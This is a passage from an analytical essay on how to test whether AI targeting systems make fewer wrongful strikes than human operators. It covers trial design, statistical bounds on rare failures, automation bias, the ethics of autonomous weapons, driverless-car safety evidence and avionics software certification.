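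Another approach is to compare civilian harm before and after a military adopted AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) did this for American strikes in Somalia and found that harm rose, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against claims that Maven made strikes more accurate. It cannot establish that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there and carried out more of them around the same time.

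The second premise, that people and the system do the same task, is also doubtful. A classifier that recognised every vehicle perfectly would not have prevented the Kabul strike, because the operators were right that the car was a white Toyota but wrong about what its driver was doing. At Kunduz, the crew had to reconcile a description of the target with coordinates that pointed to a field. People also do things that aren't scored as identification, such as asking a colleague or calling off a mission that no longer makes sense. A comparison restricted to labelling pictures would leave out much of the work in which these errors occurred and much of what people do to prevent them.

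### When a lower average is not enough

Suppose that people commit 20 wrongful strikes a year, spread fairly evenly over the population, and a machine would commit 10, all of them on farmers carrying long tools. The total halves, but the farmers are in more danger. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, 2016) defends the use of some autonomous weapons but argues that the moral test is whether they redistribute risk fairly. On this view, a lower total is not enough evidence, and testers have to compare error rates for each group of civilians.

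Albergotti points out that autonomy also lets a military carry out more strikes. If a machine halves the share of strikes that are wrongful and commanders respond by ordering three times as many strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises by half. Supporters can reply that the extra strikes may shorten a war or replace cruder weapons, but a lower error rate is not evidence for that strategic claim.

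### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would give human operators and the model the same cases, such as recorded sensor feeds and intelligence files from exercises, with the same information and time limit. If the model can search a week of imagery in a second, it has a real advantage over the operators, but testers should measure that separately from the quality of judgment.

The correct answers must come from a source independent of both the human decision-makers and the AI model. On a test range, the organisers know what they placed there. For real operations, independent investigators have to establish the truth afterwards, and they rarely look into attacks that nobody complained about or vehicles that operators decided to spare. A comparison based only on known disasters would therefore make people look worse than they are.

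The model should be compared with the full team that would do the job, including its lawyers and its procedures for a second opinion, rather than with a single volunteer in a laboratory. It should also be compared with people who use the model in a limited way. Software that checked the gunship's coordinates against the list of protected sites and could block the attack might have saved the hospital at Kunduz without choosing any target itself. If a model that can only object to strikes prevents most human errors, Arkin's argument supports that arrangement at least as well as full delegation.

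The model's error rate can be compared with that of human decision-makers using a non-inferiority trial, a method from medical research that tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose people would wrongly engage 2% of the non-targets in the test, and officials decide that the model's rate may be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. The model passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference (the model's error rate minus the human one) is below 0.5 percentage points.

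The number of cases each side must judge is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [h(1 − h) + m(1 − m)] ÷ d²

Here h and m are the true error rates of the people and the model, and d is the margin. The value 1.645 limits a model that is exactly half a percentage point worse than the people to a 5% chance of passing. The value 0.842 gives a model that is as good as the people an 80% chance of passing. With h and m both at 0.02 and d at 0.005, the people and the model must each be tested on about 9,700 non-targets. If the people make 194 errors on that many cases, the model can make up to 15 more and still pass.

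The formula applies when the two sides judge separate cases. If both judge the same cases and half of their errors coincide, about 4,900 cases are enough, because the shared errors cancel out. But operators differ in skill, so testing a few of them on thousands of cases each would reveal little about operators in general. Rarer errors require a much larger test. If people wrongly engage one non-target in 1,000 and the margin is again a quarter of their rate, each side needs nearly 200,000 cases.

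A supplier could also make the model look closer to human performance by filling the test with easy cases. Suppose the model errs on 5% of difficult cases and people on 2%, a gap six times the margin. If nine out of ten test cases are so easy that neither gets them wrong, the overall error rates become 0.5% and 0.2%, and the 0.3-point gap is within the margin. Officials therefore need to decide the mix of cases before the test and set separate margins for hard conditions and for protected groups. They also need a second test for missed targets.

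Setting the margin means deciding how many additional wrongful strikes are tolerable. A margin of half a percentage point allows up to 5,000 more per million non-targets. If each new model only has to come within half a point of its predecessor, four replacements could raise the error rate from 2% to 4%, so each version should be compared with the original human baseline. Someone who fully accepts Arkin's argument would demand more than non-inferiority, because his case for replacing people depends on the machine being better.

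### One model in thousands of weapons

Two systems with the same average error rate can carry very different risks of catastrophe. If 1,000 human operators each judge one doubtful vehicle a day, and each independently gets it wrong 1% of the time, they commit about ten wrongful strikes a day and rarely more than 20. Suppose 1,000 copies of one model replace them, and the model fails only in a certain kind of dust haze that covers the whole front one day in 100. The average is still ten wrongful strikes a day, but all of them happen on the hazy days, 1,000 at a time.

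Real cases fall in between. If n weapons each err with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, the variance of the number of errors is:

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the 1,000 weapons, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the standard deviation from about 3 errors a day to about 32. Copies of a model share their weights and often their prompt, so similar inputs tend to produce similar mistakes. An enemy who discovers one such mistake can exploit it against every copy.

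People's errors are correlated too. Soldiers share training and doctrine, and at Minab everyone who relied on the same outdated record would have repeated its error. But people differ in experience and temperament, and one of them may object before the next strike.

Copying also has an advantage, which bears on Arkin's fourth premise. Once engineers have found and fixed a fault, they can update every weapon. No one can do this with people. Investigators described a crew fitting the evidence to what they expected in the Vincennes incident, and again in the Kabul incident 33 years later. But updating helps only if someone notices the fault in time, which is difficult if 1,000 weapons fire within minutes and nobody inspects what they hit. Retraining a neural network can also introduce new errors elsewhere, so the repaired model must be tested again.

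### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who used it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

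Professionals can also be misled by automated advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Like targeting officers, radiologists judge ambiguous images and are accountable for the result.

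Knowledge of AI may help people somewhat to avoid trusting it too much or too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so we cannot predict from the study how an officer would behave after approving 50 correct recommendations in a row.

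In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system misclassified the jet as a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the system's software and called for more operator involvement.

Automation bias weakens human approval as a safeguard. Suppose a model nominates a wrong target in 2% of cases. An operator who judges independently and catches nine out of ten of these errors reduces the error rate to 0.2%. If reliance on the model means the operator catches only four in ten, the error rate is 1.2%, six times as high, even though the formal procedure is the same. Witnesses at a hearing in September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster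 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, likewise warned in Albergotti's article against relying on machine outputs so heavily that human review is cut short.

Automation bias distorts the comparison between people and machines. If operators already work with AI advice, their error rate includes mistakes the AI caused. A new model could then outperform this baseline and still be worse than people working alone. Testers therefore need results for people working alone, people using the model, and the model by itself. They should also insert deliberately wrong advice and measure how often people reject it.

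Supporters of delegation can use this evidence to argue that removing operators who approve nearly everything loses little. That is true of operators who have seconds to decide and see only the model's summary. Giving them more time and a source of information independent of the model may be a better remedy than removing them, and a fair test would include that option too.

### The objection that reliability is not enough

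Some critics hold that no error rate would justify letting a machine decide to kill a person. In an influential paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each wrongful death. In his view, the programmers cannot fairly be blamed for a choice they could neither predict nor control, the commander did not make that choice, and a machine cannot meaningfully be punished. He concludes that if nobody can be held responsible, the weapon should not be used.

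Simpson and Müller reply that the problem is familiar from engineering. A regulator decides how often a type of bridge may fail, and if builders meet that standard, a collapse can be an accident that is nobody's fault. The regulator is still responsible for the standard, and the builders for meeting it. This makes reliability evidence more important, because an official who approves a weapon without an adequate test would be answerable for its mistakes. It also requires a published tolerance, which the Pentagon's "acceptable levels" do not provide.

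Others point out that human control does not guarantee accountability either. The US military disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz strike but nobody over the Kabul strike. Sparrow's defenders can answer that the military at least had people it could have held responsible for Kabul.

The argument from dignity is harder to answer with test results. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow suggests that even in war people owe their enemies minimal respect, and that this requires a relationship between killer and killed that a machine cannot have. The usual reply is that a soldier killed by distant artillery or a landmine receives no personal consideration either, and that a civilian would probably prefer a smaller chance of being killed to a more respectful killer. Sparrow accepts that machines might save lives and that the intuition about respect is partly conventional, but he does not think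 this removes the wrong of letting machines kill.

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended banning those designed or used to target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others with limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use, provided humans supervise them and can intervene. A system that shoots down drones over a cleared sea area could meet these conditions if tests showed that it behaved predictably. Under the ICRC's position, a system that chooses people to attack in a city would be banned however well it performed compared with human operators.

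## Statistical demonstration: how many trials would be enough

A limit on errors is useful only if testers can tell whether a system meets it. A system that attacks none of the 500 farm trucks in a test could still have a false engagement rate well above zero. If it attacks one truck in 500 on average, it has a 37% chance of passing that test without a mistake.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system would engage a share p of all non-targets. Testers show it n non-targets, which they draw at random from the conditions in which it will operate. If the trials are independent, the probability of no wrongful engagement is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers take as their upper bound the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

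(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the 500 trucks, the bound is 0.6%, or about one in 167.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
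|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Narrow delegation takes far fewer trials to justify than broad delegation. The system over a cleared sea area would be held to one wrongful strike a year by an error rate of one in 3,650. Testers need about 10,900 failure-free trials to show that rate, which would take about eight days at one staged encounter a minute. To show the same yearly limit for the system that meets 9,950 non-targets a day, they need about 10.9 million failure-free trials, which would take almost 21 years at the same pace.

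Setting separate limits for ambulances and other protected groups multiplies the number of trials needed. If officials set a limit of one in 1,000 for each of five groups in each of four kinds of conditions, testers need to run 20 separate tests, with nearly 60,000 trials in total.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean result, not that the system is 95% likely to be good enough. If a supplier submits 20 models with failure rates just above the bound, about one will pass.

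A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A model with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 2,995 trials without a failure, and a model with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by running more trials and allowing one failure. With 4,740 trials, the model with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 92% of the time.

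Each further failure makes the required test longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on control software that learns by trial and error, gives the numbers for a less demanding failure-rate limit of 5% at 90% confidence: 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten. Testers have to fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because extending the test after every failure until the result is acceptable gives a bad system several chances to pass. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this problem by using intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops, but this generally takes more trials.

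### One failure per billion hours

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Demonstrating civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running side by side, the test would still last 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single test unit would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 units tested simultaneously would run for 114 years before the first failure.

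They then tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Redundancy did not solve the problem either. If three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run a test about as long as the one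 they hoped to avoid. A vote among several foundation models has the same weakness, because the models may have learned from much of the same data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a system has worked for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it works for a further t hours is:

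t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Even if a developer's method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same reasoning gives a probability of only 11/12, or about 92%, that it succeeds in the next. Littlewood and Strigini noted that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers therefore also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms.

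These arguments concern extremely low failure rates and do not rule out measuring higher ones. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence research laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Running the 10,900 trials for the system at sea is realistic.

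Butler and Finelli also identified an exception for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives one input a day in use, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate even the aviation figure in 1.3 years. This matters for targeting because a weapon makes few decisions compared with an aircraft's flight controls. A computer could run 10.9 million recorded cases at one per second in about four months, but it would be hard to find that many independent cases for which somebody knows the right answer. Butler and Finelli warned that checking the answer often takes much longer than running the program.

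### Counting evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's observer started with no opinion, but assessors usually know something about how a system works. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it after each trial. But a convenient prior may contain assumptions that nobody can justify, and when failures are rare, those assumptions can determine the result.

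Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident the system meets a strict engineering target. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, the result of Zhao and colleagues simplifies to approximately:

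n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

Here p is the failure rate to rule out, ε is the engineering target, and θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the target. The 19 comes from requiring 95% confidence after the trials (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If p is one in 1,000 and ε is one in 100,000, assessors who start out 90% confident need about 750 trials, those who start at 50% need about 2,970, and those who start at 10% need about 5,190. The classical figure of 2,995 is close to what a cautious assessor starting at even odds would need.

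The reduction in testing depends entirely on whether the assessors can justify their 90% prior confidence. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A weapon could have such a subsystem to enforce its limits on time and area. Nothing comparable exists for a foundation model's judgment that a truck is carrying ammunition, so an assessor would have little basis for high prior confidence in that judgment. This method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering target, however long a test runs without failures.

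Poor records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can raise false alarms or miss real dangers. In one case, after a single failure of known type, a cautious assessor can justify no confidence at all, however many successes follow. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the same assessor appears to regain full confidence after a finite number of successes. For a weapon, this is a reason to log wrongful engagements and missed targets separately.

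### Clustered trials

All of these calculations treat trials as independent, and test data for targeting often are not. Suppose testers collect 10,000 images by filming 100 scenes and taking 100 images from each. If a model recognises the farm truck in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, so the second frame adds little. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

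effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of images per scene and ρ is the correlation between results within a scene. With a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 images provide about as much evidence as 326 independent ones. If the model makes no mistakes on them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.9%, whereas the rule of three applied to all 10,000 images would give 0.03%.

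More frames from the same scenes would hardly help. Even with unlimited images, 100 scenes with this correlation would be equivalent to at most about 333 independent trials. To reach the equivalent of 2,995, testers could film about 920 scenes with 100 images each, or about 1,110 scenes with ten images each. The second plan requires roughly an eighth as many labeled images.

A test with no failures also can't show how failures cluster, so testers have to estimate the correlation between failures from similar systems or from the model's confidence scores. The cautious alternative is to count each scene as one trial, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of scenes with any failure.

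Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures cluster in operation. A system may enter conditions it handles badly and stay there for some time, or an initial error may corrupt its internal state and make later errors more likely. A foundation model that works as an agent is vulnerable to the second problem, since its earlier outputs become part of its later input. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become less confident after a long run of successes. Testers would see the same run if failures came in clusters and the test had not yet reached one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, also warns that its statistical guarantees rest on modelling assumptions that the tests do not check.

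### Ways to need fewer trials

Stratified testing divides the operational domain into parts and tests each one separately. It saves the most trials when failures can occur only in a small part. Suppose conventional software blocks the weapon's release for 99% of non-targets, and the model decides only about the remaining 1%. To show an overall failure rate of one in 10,000, testers need only show a rate of one in 100 within that part, which takes 299 trials instead of 29,956. This assumes that the blocking software never fails and that the 1% figure holds in the field.

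Ray and Thakkar built a tool on a similar principle. It uses logical analysis to prove how a program behaves in some regions of its input space, and samples randomly only from the rest. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in particular regions, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. The tool requires a known distribution of inputs and code that a solver can analyse. Engineers could use it on the software that surrounds a foundation model, but could hardly use it on the model's weights.

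Importance sampling tests difficult cases more often than they occur in the field, then weights the results to correct for this. If dust haze accounts for 1% of encounters in the field and half of those in the test, each failure in haze counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Testers see more failures per trial, so they can estimate a low rate more precisely. However, they must know how common haze will be. If it accounts for 5% of encounters instead of 1%, haze will cause five times as many failures as they estimated. The correction also cannot account for failures in conditions they left out of the test.

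A related technique, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into more likely stages. A wrongful strike on a bus might require a tracking error, then a misidentification, then a failed second look. If each stage goes wrong in one case in 100 once the previous one has, the probability of a wrongful strike is one in a million, and testers can measure each stage with a few thousand trials. They have to start each later stage with realistic cases in which the previous stage has already failed, because a bus that looks enough like a missile launcher to be misidentified once is more likely than an average bus to be misidentified on a second look.

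Testers can also search for failures adaptively, using each result to choose the next test. This finds faults quickly, but the share of tests that fail is not a failure rate, because the search concentrates on weak spots. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence an unsuccessful search provides. Suppose a search would find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe. It would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. If the search would find a failure in 90% of both kinds of system, finding nothing is no evidence either way. The calculation therefore requires testers to know both percentages, which they could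 estimate only by trying the search on systems whose safety they already know.

Simulation makes it practical to run many more trials. By 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. But simulated trials are informative only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that make the system fail. If the simulated trucks lack the mud or glare that confuses the model, a billion successful runs will not reveal the problem. Testers can run the same cases in the simulator and on a test range and compare the results, but the rule of three applies to this comparison too. If 3,000 independent pairs all match, testers can rule out only mismatches that affect more than about one case in 1,000.

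### Why an update can void earlier trials

Trials are evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They believed the only way to gain high confidence in a repair was to run the new version for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing a driverless car would need after an update if the earlier version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to satisfy its assessors. If the assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original test. For a foundation model, it is hard to see how anyone could be 99% confident that retraining had made nothing worse.

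Rerunning recorded cases on the new version takes little effort, so they may still be useful after an update. But if the developers used those cases to repair the model or to choose between candidate versions, good results on them are no longer independent evidence. Testers need a reserve of cases that the developers have never seen, and they use up part of it whenever they disclose a failure so that the developers can fix it.

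### Driverless cars as an example of evidence from operation

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. Showing that they were 20% better would take about 5 billion miles, with some deaths along the way. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need over 12 years to cover 275 million miles.

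Zhao and colleagues recalculated the lower figure with conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors who were 90% confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need only 69 million miles, while those who were 10% confident would need 476 million.

Waymo has since driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's lower figure of 275 million miles. In September 2026 the company reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 271 million driverless miles and that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. The figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. With numbers this large,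 chance is a minor concern. They do not settle the question about deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's figure assumed a single unchanged vehicle and no fatalities.

The remaining doubts are about the comparison with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The difference also varied by city, with a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles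 in San Francisco* (2026).

No comparable record exists for war. Cars' exposure is measured in miles driven, but armed forces publish no equivalent figure. Witnesses, police reports and insurance claims document crashes, whereas people harmed by a strike may be in enemy territory, with no way to report it to the force that fired. The places, targets and tactics in a war can also change within weeks, while cars drive the same streets for years.

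Individual lethal decisions are also harder to judge afterwards than those of a driverless car. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors score a monitor in such a car. When the monitor lets the car continue, later sensor data show whether that was safe. When it brakes, assessors reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. After a weapon strikes a truck, the truck and its cargo may be too badly damaged to identify. If the weapon holds its fire, the truck drives out of view, and assessors may never learn what it was carrying.

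Trying to build a perfect record could itself kill people. Over the 10.9 million encounters needed for the system that meets 9,950 non-targets a day, a weapon with ten times the permitted error rate would carry out about 30 wrongful strikes. Commanders would probably notice the problem before reaching that total, but only because people had died.

A navy could gather much of the evidence about a ship's defence system in peacetime by having it monitor ordinary air traffic with its weapons disconnected. Each airliner or helicopter that the system correctly left alone would be a trial. Repeated flights by the same aircraft on the same route would provide less evidence than the same number of varied flights, and none of these trials would show how the system treats a damaged friendly aircraft returning from combat.

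## Avionics certification: evidence from how a system is built

Airliners depend on software whose failure could kill everyone on board, but nobody could run the billions of hours of tests needed to show that it fails rarely enough. Regulators accept this software largely on evidence of how its makers specified, wrote and checked it, which engineers call development assurance. In principle, development assurance could also provide evidence of a weapon's reliability that testing can't.

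### Severity and the one-in-a-billion figure

The main American guidance on the safety of aircraft systems is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular known as AC 25.1309-1B. Manufacturers list the ways each system could fail and classify each of these "failure conditions" by its worst effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the software must be developed.

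| Class | Typical worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

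The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

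(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The figure combines an old accident rate, a rough estimate and a round number. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have one severe accident per million hours from those conditions alone, which was the rate from all causes combined before Concorde. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed with it have been acceptably safe in service, but warns that it is not a target for the accident rate.

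Officials could apply the same method to a weapon without adopting aviation's failure rate. If they tolerated one wrongful strike a year and divided it equally among ten possible causes, each cause could lead to one strike in ten years. Engineers could calculate the probability of a broken abort link from the failure rates of its parts. That calculation would not work for misidentifying a truck, because the error cannot be broken down into parts with their own failure rates.

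Besides meeting the probability requirement, a system must be designed so that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must also look for common causes that could disable several safeguards at once. In targeting, this rule would forbid any design in which one model's misidentification is enough to kill a family in a car. Adding a second model would satisfy the rule only if it were unlikely to make the same mistake.

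Under the circular, a manufacturer whose design relies on pilots to deal with a failure must also verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can act in time. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. A weapons programme that relies on an operator to catch a model's mistakes would need at least the same verification, and experiments on automation bias suggest that many operators would fail it.

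### Errors in the design

The probabilities in the table suit hardware, which breaks more or less at random. A programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the triggering input occurs. Engineers traditionally found such mistakes through inspection and exhaustive testing, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. It says that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. The manufacturer may then use development assurance, which is more rigorous when a failure could have worse consequences. Nobody measures the software's failure rate, and completing the process does not prove that the rate is below one in a billion.

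The best argument for trusting the process is the safety record of the airliners built under it, but that record also shows that the process is weakest at catching errors in the specification and the assumptions behind it. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification let one sensor trigger it, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Congress afterwards told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the 2024 circular implements that instruction.

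### DO-178C and where it breaks down

The FAA recognises DO-178C, a software standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. Its highest level, Level A, has 71 objectives. A small program that blocks a weapon's release outside its authorised time and area can illustrate the central steps. Suppose the program allows the weapon to fire if it is inside its area and either its time has not run out or the commander has extended the mission.

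Engineers first write high-level requirements for what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. For the release check, these would include what to do when the position fix is missing. Nobody can write low-level requirements for a network that identifies enemy trucks. Engineers can require that it find 95% of the trucks, but this does not specify the right answer for any particular image. Labelled examples serve as a substitute for the low-level requirements. A foundation model mostly lacks even these examples, because its developer trained it on general text and images that were not chosen for identifying trucks.

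Engineers then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. If a reviewer finds code without a requirement, either someone forgot a requirement or the program does something nobody asked for. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, explains that this step fails for neural networks because a machine generates their low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs. The same weights in a foundation model may help it to recognise trucks, translate French and refuse requests, so engineers cannot delete the functions that the military did not order.

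The third step is to test each requirement with normal values, values at the limits and invalid inputs. A tester can place the weapon a metre inside the boundary and a metre outside it, and needs few other positions because the code treats all those on the same side alike. Testers can't assume this kind of consistency from a network, which may recognise a truck at 900 and 1,000 metres but miss it at 950, where the sun glints off the windscreen. They therefore have to sample at random, which brings back the thousands of trials that development assurance was supposed to avoid.

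After testing, engineers measure how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough to show this for the release check.

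| Test | Inside the area | Time remaining | Mission extended | May fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the area, tests 1 and 3 only in the time, and tests 3 and 4 only in the extension. Level B would require only tests 1 and 2, and a program that ignored extensions would pass both but fail test 4. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions it would take 1,024, whereas MC/DC can take as few as 11.

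Complete coverage does not guarantee that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer misplaces a bracket, so that the weapon may fire if it is inside its area with time remaining, or if the commander has extended the mission. This program passes all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC on it, but it would let the weapon fire anywhere after an extension. A tester who starts from the requirement that the weapon must never fire outside its area would probably test that case and find the fault. This is why the standard has engineers derive the tests from the requirements and use coverage only to look for gaps.

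For a neural network, code coverage is close to meaningless. The code repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one image exercises nearly all of it. Some researchers have proposed instead counting how many neurons the tests activate. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise this count detected fewer defects (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020).

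The last element is independence. At level A, someone other than the author has to verify 30 of the 71 objectives. A second engineer can read the release check and notice the bracket. A network has nothing comparable to read, so independence mainly means a separate team with separate test data. The separation of the data is hard to establish for a commercial foundation model, because its developer may have trained it on much of the internet, including public test images.

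DO-178C remains useful for the software that runs a neural network. It can provide good evidence that the computer multiplies the weights correctly, but a model can misidentify a farm truck even when every calculation is correct.

### Learning assurance

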